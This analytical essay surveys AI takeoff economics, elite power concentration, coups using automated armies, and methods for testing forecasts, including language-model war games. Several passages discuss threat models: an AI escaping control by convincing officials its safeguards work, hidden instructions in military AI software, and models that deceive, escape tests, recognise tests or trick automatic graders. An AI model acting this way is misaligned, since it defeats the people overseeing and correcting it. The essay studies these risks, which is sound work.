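Voting gives people influence even if nobody needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but expect them to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to write laws and even to explain them. A government would also lose less by taking rights away from people it didn't need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and outnumber humans in the electorate. Human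 voters would presumably have to allow that first, so the scenario is a better argument against giving robots the vote than against relying on elections.

People could also live on income from capital. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through corporations owned by humans, so the returns from automation would go to people. But the poorer half of American households holds only about 2.5 percent of household wealth, so if all income came from capital and ownership didn't change, that half would get about 2.5 percent of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people without capital could no longer catch up by working hard. Spreading the income more evenly would require redistributing shares while workers still had the power to demand it.

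A third defence is to give people AI advisers loyal to them. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that trusted AI systems could represent citizens and governments and negotiate in a day what now takes diplomats months. Human leaders would still make the final decisions.

Loyal advisers might not solve the problem of competition, though. At each competing firm, the manager's adviser could truthfully say that the firm will fail unless it automates. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. Advisers would help more if they could negotiate an agreement that bound all the rivals, as Davidson hopes, but someone would still have to enforce it.

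Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He points out that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest movements, and so describe a society sliding into disaster without serious opposition. This is a good objection to treating the process as inevitable, but its strength depends on when people resist, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs the strikers.

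### An elite that needs nobody

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a scenario in which the danger comes from other people rather than from AI itself. He presents it as an unlikely worst case. His model, which has no equations, has three mechanisms that could greatly amplify the effects of AI.

One danger is economic concentration. If the best AI remains expensive and hard to copy, governments that want growth and fear China will exempt its developers from ordinary rules, pay for their data centres and protect them from competitors. The developers can then buy their suppliers and customers, and raise prices for firms that can't easily go back because they have already dismissed their staff and rebuilt their work around AI. If AI is cheap and easy to copy, much of this danger disappears, although large companies selling AI applications could still gain a lot of power.

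Advanced AI could also end the mutual dependence between social classes. Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family must hire workers, sell cars and pay taxes before it can spend the profit on food and servants. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its house. It would then need no workers or customers, whereas even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants. The state would have no sales or wages to tax, and GDP could fall even as the family's standard of living rose.

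Carvalho says this can happen whether or not a few companies dominate AI. That seems right, because cheap AI doesn't give everyone land, energy and a robot factory. Many companies could therefore compete in AI while most people had no power.

The third mechanism is a collapse in human ability. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85 percent of participants in coding competitions, whereas an earlier version had matched the median. If results like this persuade enough students not to learn to code, the next generation will be worse at coding, and firms will have more reason to use AI even if it has stopped improving. This is plausible for particular skills, but students who give up coding may learn something else, and Carvalho does not estimate how large the effect would be.

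Carvalho's account works best if the elite acts as one group. Rich families and companies would still compete for land and energy, and some might seek public support against the others. He thinks citizens may have to rely on such rivalries, and he recommends using competition law to limit political power as well as high prices.

### Would a superintelligence take everything?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that self-interest could protect people even from a superintelligence that cares nothing about them. He imagines one that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step:

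| Situation | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs control different areas | Takes a little each year | People can move their production to a rival that takes less, and the AI is patient |
| One AI rules everyone | Taxes people | People would produce less after a robbery, and the AI is patient |
| A powerful AI has only one chance to take | Pays in advance | People can live on little until it pays, and the AI can wait for delivery |

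Say an AI can seize 100 units of zinc this year, after which people flee or stop producing much and it gets only 10 a year. Alternatively, it can take 30 units every year. The smaller amount pays better if a unit next year is worth enough to it compared with a unit now:

value of next year's unit ≥ (100 − 30) ÷ (100 − 10) = 78 percent

The same calculation applies to an AI with rivals and to a monopolist, although a monopolist could probably take more each year because nobody can leave. In this respect, Thompson's model supports the usual preference for a multipolar outcome, provided the rivals don't collude.

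Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose to make it safer, could encourage it to rob people. But patience depends on how long the AI expects to stay in control. During a takeoff, a better model might replace it within months, so it could have good reason to take everything now.

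The case where there is only one chance to steal comes from research on traders and bandits in precolonial Africa. If people produce only what they need to survive, there is no extra zinc to steal, so an AI that wants some has to pay for it before they make it. If a delivery is worth 100 to the AI and using the same effort elsewhere is worth 60, the AI will pay in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the value by no more than 40 percent.

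All these protections depend on people producing something worth taking. Thompson thinks they would because of *comparative advantage*. An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by leaving zinc to them and spending its time on harder problems, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist.

People who can still do useful work may not earn enough to live. If the land and energy that support one person produce 20 units of zinc with that person's labor and 100 with machines, an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips gains by replacing the person. Horses could still pull loads after the tractor was invented, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because many were no longer worth feeding. People might keep paying one another for live music or human care, but an AI that only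 wants paperclips would have no use for either.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it caused, such as pollution. But they could do so only if they still had something it wanted.

Thompson therefore agrees with Kulveit and colleagues more than it seems. Both expect the powerful to treat people better while they need those people. Thompson's argument is reassuring about a period in which AI is very powerful but still wants what people produce. It is much less reassuring once machines can produce everything the AI wants more cheaply than people can.

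### Who controls the developers

Even before machines do most of the work, a few people may already control the companies that build the most capable AI. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 is an unusually clear example. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people would hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single special share.

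Anthropic's founders wouldn't control everything, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which they can do without losing their majority vote. That vote ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

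This arrangement could make it easier for Anthropic to slow down for safety, because shareholders who wanted quick profits couldn't outvote the founders. It would also prevent shareholders from forcing the company to slow down if they thought it was being reckless. The founders still face financial pressure, since the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*).

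Anthropic's structure also weakens the argument that people could keep their influence by owning capital. Millions of people could hold its shares and receive most of its profits, and still be unable to change what the company did. Wider share ownership would help reduce poverty, but it wouldn't necessarily give people more power.

### Coups that need fewer people

A small group that controlled AI might use it to take over a government, because obedient robots would follow orders that soldiers might refuse. Coups usually need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

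MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways someone could use an automated army to take or keep power. A president could order the army to keep him in office. An insider at the company that built it could hide instructions in its software, or a foreign state could hack it. A frontier AI company might build a new force if AI made manufacturing fast enough. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies could gain political power without planning to, because a government that depended on their AI for critical operations would find it hard to refuse their demands.

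The 2025 paper *Algorithmic A-Legality* is more hopeful, arguing that autonomous AI would make dictatorships less secure because AI systems can be vulnerable to hackers, behave unpredictably and lack a soldier's loyalty. Dictators may well find AI less dependable than they hope. But an army that a dictator can't control isn't necessarily good for the public, since another small group, or the AI itself, could take it over.

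Making AI do what its owner wants solves only part of the problem, because someone planning a coup would want perfectly obedient AI. Developers could instead train military systems to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must. But someone would have to decide in advance how the systems should interpret the law, and a system that can refuse a general's orders may also refuse a legitimate attempt to correct it.

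Buying from several developers could help if every developer's systems had to approve any use of force, because plotters would then need to corrupt all of them. But if any one developer's systems could take over the whole army, each extra supplier would give plotters another way in.

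## How claims about takeoff and society can be tested

Researchers have to rely on historical comparisons, mathematical models, invented scenarios and forecasts because they can't run controlled experiments on takeoff. For example, they can't run it once with one supplier of military AI and again with five to see whether a coup happens in either case. These methods support different kinds of claim, and it is easy to treat a vivid story or a precise number as stronger evidence than it is.

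### Choosing a comparison

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate in 2008 was partly about method. Hanson extrapolated from past changes in economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such a jump, but his estimate doesn't depend on how AI works.

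Yudkowsky objected that past cases are a good guide only when the same causes apply. For example, a student who wants to know how long a thesis will take should ask how long other students took. But he argued that an AI that rewrites itself would be the first of its kind, so people would end up arguing about which past cases resembled it. He preferred to reason from how self-improvement would work, and accepted that this gives rough conclusions ("it will be fast") but no dates.

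Hanson replied that reasoning about a mechanism also leaves things out, so the choice is between abstractions. Economists have tested ideas such as diminishing returns on many industries, and he trusted those ideas in a new case more than concepts that Yudkowsky had developed for this one. It is fair to prefer tested ideas, but tests on familiar cases don't show where an idea stops working, and no economist has tested growth theory on an economy whose workers can copy themselves.

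The choice of comparison can settle the answer before anyone looks at AI. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated AI's effect on productivity from two earlier technologies, as Cunningham (2025) notes in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compilation of such estimates. One comparison makes workers about 14 percent more productive after ten years than they would otherwise be, and the other 8 percent. Less similar comparisons give much more varied answers:

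| Compare AI with | Result |
|---|---|
| American growth over the past 150 years | Income per person grows about 2% a year, as before |
| The digital wave in the United States around 2000 | 0.8 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth |
| Electrification in Europe in the 1920s | 1.3 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth |
| The beginnings of farming and industry | Output doubles every three weeks to three months |
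| The evolution of the human brain | One species leaves all the others behind |

A single historical case can show that something is possible. To estimate how likely it is, we need several cases with similar causes, preferably chosen before we know how they turned out. For example, nuclear power is weaker evidence that an accident can stop a technology once we include France, which kept building reactors. An analogy fails this test if other cases share the feature that supposedly mattered but ended differently.

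### What a model proves and what its user put in

A mathematical model makes its assumptions explicit, which is a big improvement on arguing about whether AI is "like" electricity. Some of its results follow from its structure, and others depend on the numbers its user chose. In the weak-link model, for example, slow tasks cap output whenever the elasticity of substitution is below 1, but the estimate that infinitely productive cognitive work adds only 19 percent to output depends on an elasticity of 0.3.

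Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model produces growth heading toward infinity under some assumptions and business as usual under others. We can't use such a model to predict which future to expect, but we can use it to decide what to measure. Moll and Imas make a similar point by producing explosive growth from an extended undergraduate model with innocuous-looking parameter values. Because explosive growth is so easy to produce in a model, doing so is no evidence that it will happen.

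Low forecasts need the same scrutiny. The lowest in Cunningham's compilation is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of American tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In his model, AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each automated task, and labour is a little over half of total costs, so productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade. Even if AI took over half of all tasks with the same savings, the formula would give productivity growth of only about three-quarters of a percentage point a year. It has no term for AI that speeds up research, so it could not produce explosive growth however capable AI became.

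A result that holds for every parameter value in a model can still be wrong if the model's structure is wrong. The race models differ on whether developers should know more about their rivals, mainly because only some of them include developers' responses to each other. Finding this required comparing models, because changing the parameters of any one model would not have revealed it.

The best test of a model is to compare its predictions with facts its builders did not use. With its default settings, Epoch AI's *GATE* gives an optimal AI investment of about $25 trillion for 2025, roughly a fifth of world output. Actual investment was a small fraction of that. Investors may have been too cautious, they may have been unable to capture the benefits, or the model may overstate the returns. *GATE* would be easier to test if its builders had said beforehand what gap would count against it. Its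 lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect the 30 percent annual growth the model produces.

Old predictions can also be checked against what happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that accelerating technology would let the economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year with American data from 2002 to 2024. Growth averaged a little over 2 percent. Computers improved enormously in those years, so the weak step in his argument was the inference from better computers to faster growth, which current arguments about AI often make too.

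### Thousands of runs

Analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when people cannot agree on a model's inputs or even on how likely different values are. In such cases, analysts choose a range of values for each input, draw thousands of combinations and run the model on each. They then look for what distinguishes the runs that ended badly from the rest. Sytsma used this method in 4,000 simulations of national dominance.

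As with Sytsma's results, a share of runs is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. Under the condition given earlier, AI research speeds itself up if λ (the return to effort) exceeds β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). If an analyst draws λ evenly between 0.4 and 1 and β evenly between 0 and 1, progress accelerates in 70 percent of runs. If the range for β is 0 to 2, the figure falls to 35 percent. It falls because the analyst considers a wider range reasonable, not because anything about AI has changed, and the dividing line is λ = β in both cases.

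This can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 in every run and prevents a loss of 20 in the runs where progress accelerates. It is worth taking if the chance of acceleration is above 5 percent, so people who put that chance at 35 percent and people who put it at 70 percent can agree to take it. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

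The method works badly if it draws related inputs independently, such as a government's attitude to AI research and its attitude to AI in hospitals. Running one model 4,000 times also doesn't test the model's structure. If a different structure would reverse the choice of policy, the extra runs only make the first answer look more reliable.

### Why detail is not evidence

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. The company's AI agents take over more and more of its research, China steals one of its models, and in late 2027 researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and regains control, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

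Writing a story in this much detail forces authors to make vague worries specific. If they worry that a company might ignore warning signs, they have to decide who sees the evidence, who votes on it and how far behind China is that month. They may also discover that their plot needs chips that no factory could have made by then, or depends on a law that would come too late.

But each added detail makes a story less likely. If a plot needs ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given those before it, the whole plot has an 11 percent chance. People tend to feel that detail makes a story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade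 Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the combined event could not happen without the break in relations.

Scenarios that give dates can be checked against events. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios, which differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one actor or several control its development. Each has two endings and a list of assumptions. In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, funding for data centres dries up, and progress has flattened by late 2026. Instead, progress sped up, and Anthropic was still committing to huge leases for compute. The scenario was right that coding agents would become routine in software teams and that AI systems would learn to trick automatic graders. The failed predictions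 are evidence against an early plateau, but they have little bearing on a later one.

The Centre chose its scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking, so they are not a sample of likely futures, and giving each a one-in-five chance would be arbitrary. They are more useful for trying out policies, such as the hypothetical 90-day review of new models before release. In one ending of Plateau, a company releases an open-weight model in late 2027 and outsiders break its safeguards by December. A review might have found the weakness first, but it would do nothing in a world where one company automates its research in secret.

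### War games, and language models as players

In a war game, people take the roles of companies and governments and respond to each other, so no single author controls the plot. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. A game can reveal a move planners had missed. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the simulated American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organizers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. A game's result can therefore depend on its rules as much as on its players' skill. Games also can't show how often something would happen, because players know that nothing real is at stake and the same organizers usually write the rules each time.

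Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, so they would be useful substitutes for human players if they played like people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models in a simplified AI race that people had already played. In each round, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also brings a larger immediate reward. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two companies split it if they are tied. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

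From these rules we can calculate the average payoff to a company when both companies make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a 10 percent risk, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, a company that has to stick to one choice does best by matching its rival, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. In the earlier experiment with people, play did not clearly differ between the 60 and 90 percent risks. Whether a player later chose Unsafe seemed to depend on what the rival had just done, who was ahead and how the player had started.

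The language models' policies were more extreme and less varied than people's. Two models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond very differently to the same situation. Adding more companies had no consistent effect. Before interpreting these results, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing how it had to give its answer, could change how it played even under the same rules.

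Too little variety can make a simulation misleading even when its averages are right. Imagine five companies, each with a 20 percent chance of having a reckless leader. If the leaders are independent, the chance that at least one is reckless is 67 percent. If copies of one model with a 20 percent chance of being reckless play all five, either all the leaders are reckless or none is, so the chance is 20 percent. For now, language models seem useful for finding flaws in a game's rules before people play it. They would be better stand-ins for people if they passed tests of understanding, kept the same strategy when only the wording changed, and reproduced the range of choices people make. If companies one day let AI agents make such decisions, the agents' own behaviour will be worth studying, but the results apply only to the models and prompts in the experiment.

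### Asking experts

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before.

Sarma and colleagues, whose report was mostly drafted by language models, give these figures correctly but explain the second one wrongly. They write that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore mainly shows how strongly the wording affects the answer. The report also calls the survey the most recent large one and cites it as a 2025 publication, but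 the respondents answered before reasoning models existed.

Economists and AI insiders disagree far more about growth. The forecasts in Cunningham's compilation run from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to *GATE*'s 30 percent. Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. The International Monetary Fund's 0.2 points is for Europe, and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points is for the ten years after most businesses adopt AI. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 18 percent is what their model produces if AI automates all work within 20 years, not a prediction that it will.

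*Conditional forecasts* deal with this problem by asking everyone what would happen if the same thing were true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for growth forecasts under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. The survey included *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. These are the median forecasts of annual American growth in 2045–2049:

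| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, so if it would add one percentage point to growth, it raises their overall forecast by only about 0.14 points. Someone who expected 15 percent growth in that scenario would add 1.75 points at the same probability. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that they disagree mainly about whether such AI will arrive.

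The survey is better evidence on this than a collection of forecasts with different definitions, but it has limits. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished it, and the final sample had 69 economists and 27 people from the AI industry. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the answers, although some experts expected much more. Respondents who doubted the rapid scenario may have struggled to imagine it fully.

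Anthropic has also published conditional forecasts, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year in its three scenarios and 12 percent unemployment in the last. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) argues that economic studies of AI nearly always examine how much more people could produce and seldom what the extra production would be for. If that is right, a forecast that assumes a given level of AI capability still leaves the second question unanswered.

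Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts that are conditional on policy, so that officials can see what difference their choices make. But a difference between two conditional forecasts may not be an effect of the policy. Suppose forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the great powers sign a treaty and 20 percent if they don't. The treaty might not cause any of that difference, because governments that trust each other enough to sign one might not have raced anyway. Most conditional forecasts also go unchecked. For example, only one of Karger and colleagues' three scenarios can come true, so nobody will learn how good the forecasts for the other two were.

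### Why arguing has not helped

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that rewarded people for understanding the other side. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part; Asterisk reverses these numbers. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. At first, the median superforecaster gave this a 5 percent chance and the median AI expert 25 percent. After months of exchanging arguments, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' median had not changed. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on their opponents' arguments, and again the two sides did not converge.

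According to Asterisk, people are right not to change their minds much, because the arguments are weak. By Bayes' rule, raising someone's probability of explosive growth from 2.5 to 25 percent would take evidence about 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. A growth model that can be made to produce either result provides far weaker evidence. People therefore rely on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of watching other predictions succeed or fail. This suggests that new measurements will achieve more than repeating the same debate, though it doesn't mean the two sides are equally right.

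### A bet on 15 percent

Bets make people commit to a definition and a date. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one made in August. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that at some point by the end of 2033, American output per person would be at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If statisticians ever include AI systems in the population, the bet will still count only humans.

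At these odds the bet is fair if the chance is 20 percent, so it mainly shows that one side puts the chance above that and the other below. It doesn't test everything they believe, since Moll considers growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely but would still win if growth reached 12. The outcome may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one person puts the chance at 40 percent and another at 2 percent. Explosive growth would favour the first person's view by 20 to 1, but its absence would favour the second's by only 98 to 60.

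Nor do stakes measure fear of catastrophe. Someone who expects a takeoff to kill everybody has no reason to bet on it, since nobody would collect. Someone who expects it to make everybody rich may not care much about winning $40,000. (MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on risks such as those from AI.)

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI can affect the outcomes they predict, because investors and governments act on them. Investors who believe in rapid progress pay for the chips that make it possible. Officials who hear that a rival is racing to develop AI may start to race too. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its baseline forecast for the first time in February 2026. CSIS says the government is counting on such gains to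 offset the damage from trade barriers and immigration restrictions. If so, optimism about AI could slow growth by making the government more willing to accept that damage.

Warnings can prevent what they predict. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 20 percent if nobody issued a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to take precautions that reduce the risk by half a point. A forecast of 20 percent would then be wrong, because it would reduce the chance to 10 percent. The only forecast that remains true after people react to it is about 13.3 percent, because 20 − 0.5 × 13.3 ≈ 13.3. In practice nobody knows how strongly people will react, but forecasters can state what they assume others will do, so that a successful warning doesn't later look like a false alarm.

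### The dispute over GDP

Moll's bet and Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff both rely on output. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that this is a mistake, because people preparing for AI should care most about the *point of no return*, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. Some AI capabilities will speed up growth after a delay, and others could bring about the point of no return after a different delay. There is no good reason to expect the two to happen together, and growth could easily speed up only after the point of no return.

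For example, an AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but it could effectively run a political faction. Two superpowers in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. An AI that wanted to escape control might only have to convince officials that its safeguards were working, which is much easier than rebuilding the world's factories. The reverse is also possible. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people have years of warnings and AI products before the danger peaks, but adoption is so slow that annual economic growth then jumps from 3 to 300 percent. That would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test.

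Kokotajlo also gives the historical example that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output had hardly begun to accelerate. The example is weaker than it looks, because growth was already rising in some of the leading countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700. This is a reason to watch the leading countries instead of the world as a whole, but it doesn't weaken his other arguments.

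Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by five conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied AI systems are, how worried people are, how widely progress is spread, and how strange the world has become. These are closer to what we care about than economic output is, but he admits that they lack precise tests. Someone who predicts that the world will get "crazy" can nearly always claim to have been right. The advantage of output is that official statisticians publish it regularly, using rules that weren't designed to support a position on AI.

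Those rules miss some of what AI does, as Moll and Imas acknowledge. If free medical advice from an AI replaces visits to a doctor, patients may be better off while measured output falls. An earlier wager, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, therefore adds a physical measure, energy use. One side wins if either world output or world energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak before 2043. Energy use needs no adjustment for prices, though better chips could let AI do much more without using more electricity.

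Market prices could give earlier warning than output, because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save. If enough investors held either belief, long-term interest rates should rise after adjusting for inflation. But rates also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing, and investors may be wrong. Output remains the right measure for an economic takeoff and for questions about taxes or public debt, but it could rise far too late to warn of a capability takeoff.

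### What to watch

The four outcomes of a takeoff need separate indicators, since one can change while the others stay put:

| Outcome | Early sign | Later confirmation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Progress on private tests; share of AI research that AI does alone | Output and energy use | Developers may hide their best models |
| Number of leading actors | Followers' lag in months, counting internal models; each developer's share of research chips | How many developers can train a leading model from scratch | Followers may copy models they could not build |
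| Chance of catastrophe | How often models deceive or escape in realistic tests; how long developers use models before outsiders test them | Serious accidents | Models may recognise tests, and companies may conceal accidents |
| Who benefits and who rules | Who owns and controls AI companies; how many people must agree before anyone can use force | Household incomes; whether rulers still leave office when they lose elections | People may get richer while losing influence |

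Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results should make officials reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Deciding in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

Researchers can also use indicators to test whether structure matters when a policy changes for some developers and not for others. Suppose the United States relaxed its chip controls, and over the next year Chinese developers' lag behind the leading developers fell from seven months to four, while the lag of American followers stayed at six. That would be evidence that access to chips affects how many developers stay near the front. If both lags fell by three months, something else would probably be responsible. One comparison would not settle much, because there are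 few countries and many things change at once, but it would address what happens under a different structure more directly than an analogy with steam engines does.

The chance of catastrophe is the hardest to test, because a good record is weak evidence of safety. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, which would mean 30,000 attempts a day at a company that runs it a million times daily. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence too. A world with a 10 percent annual risk has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years unharmed, compared with 90 percent for a world with a 1 percent risk. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower risk estimate by less than three to one, and in some forecasts the takeoff is over well before then.
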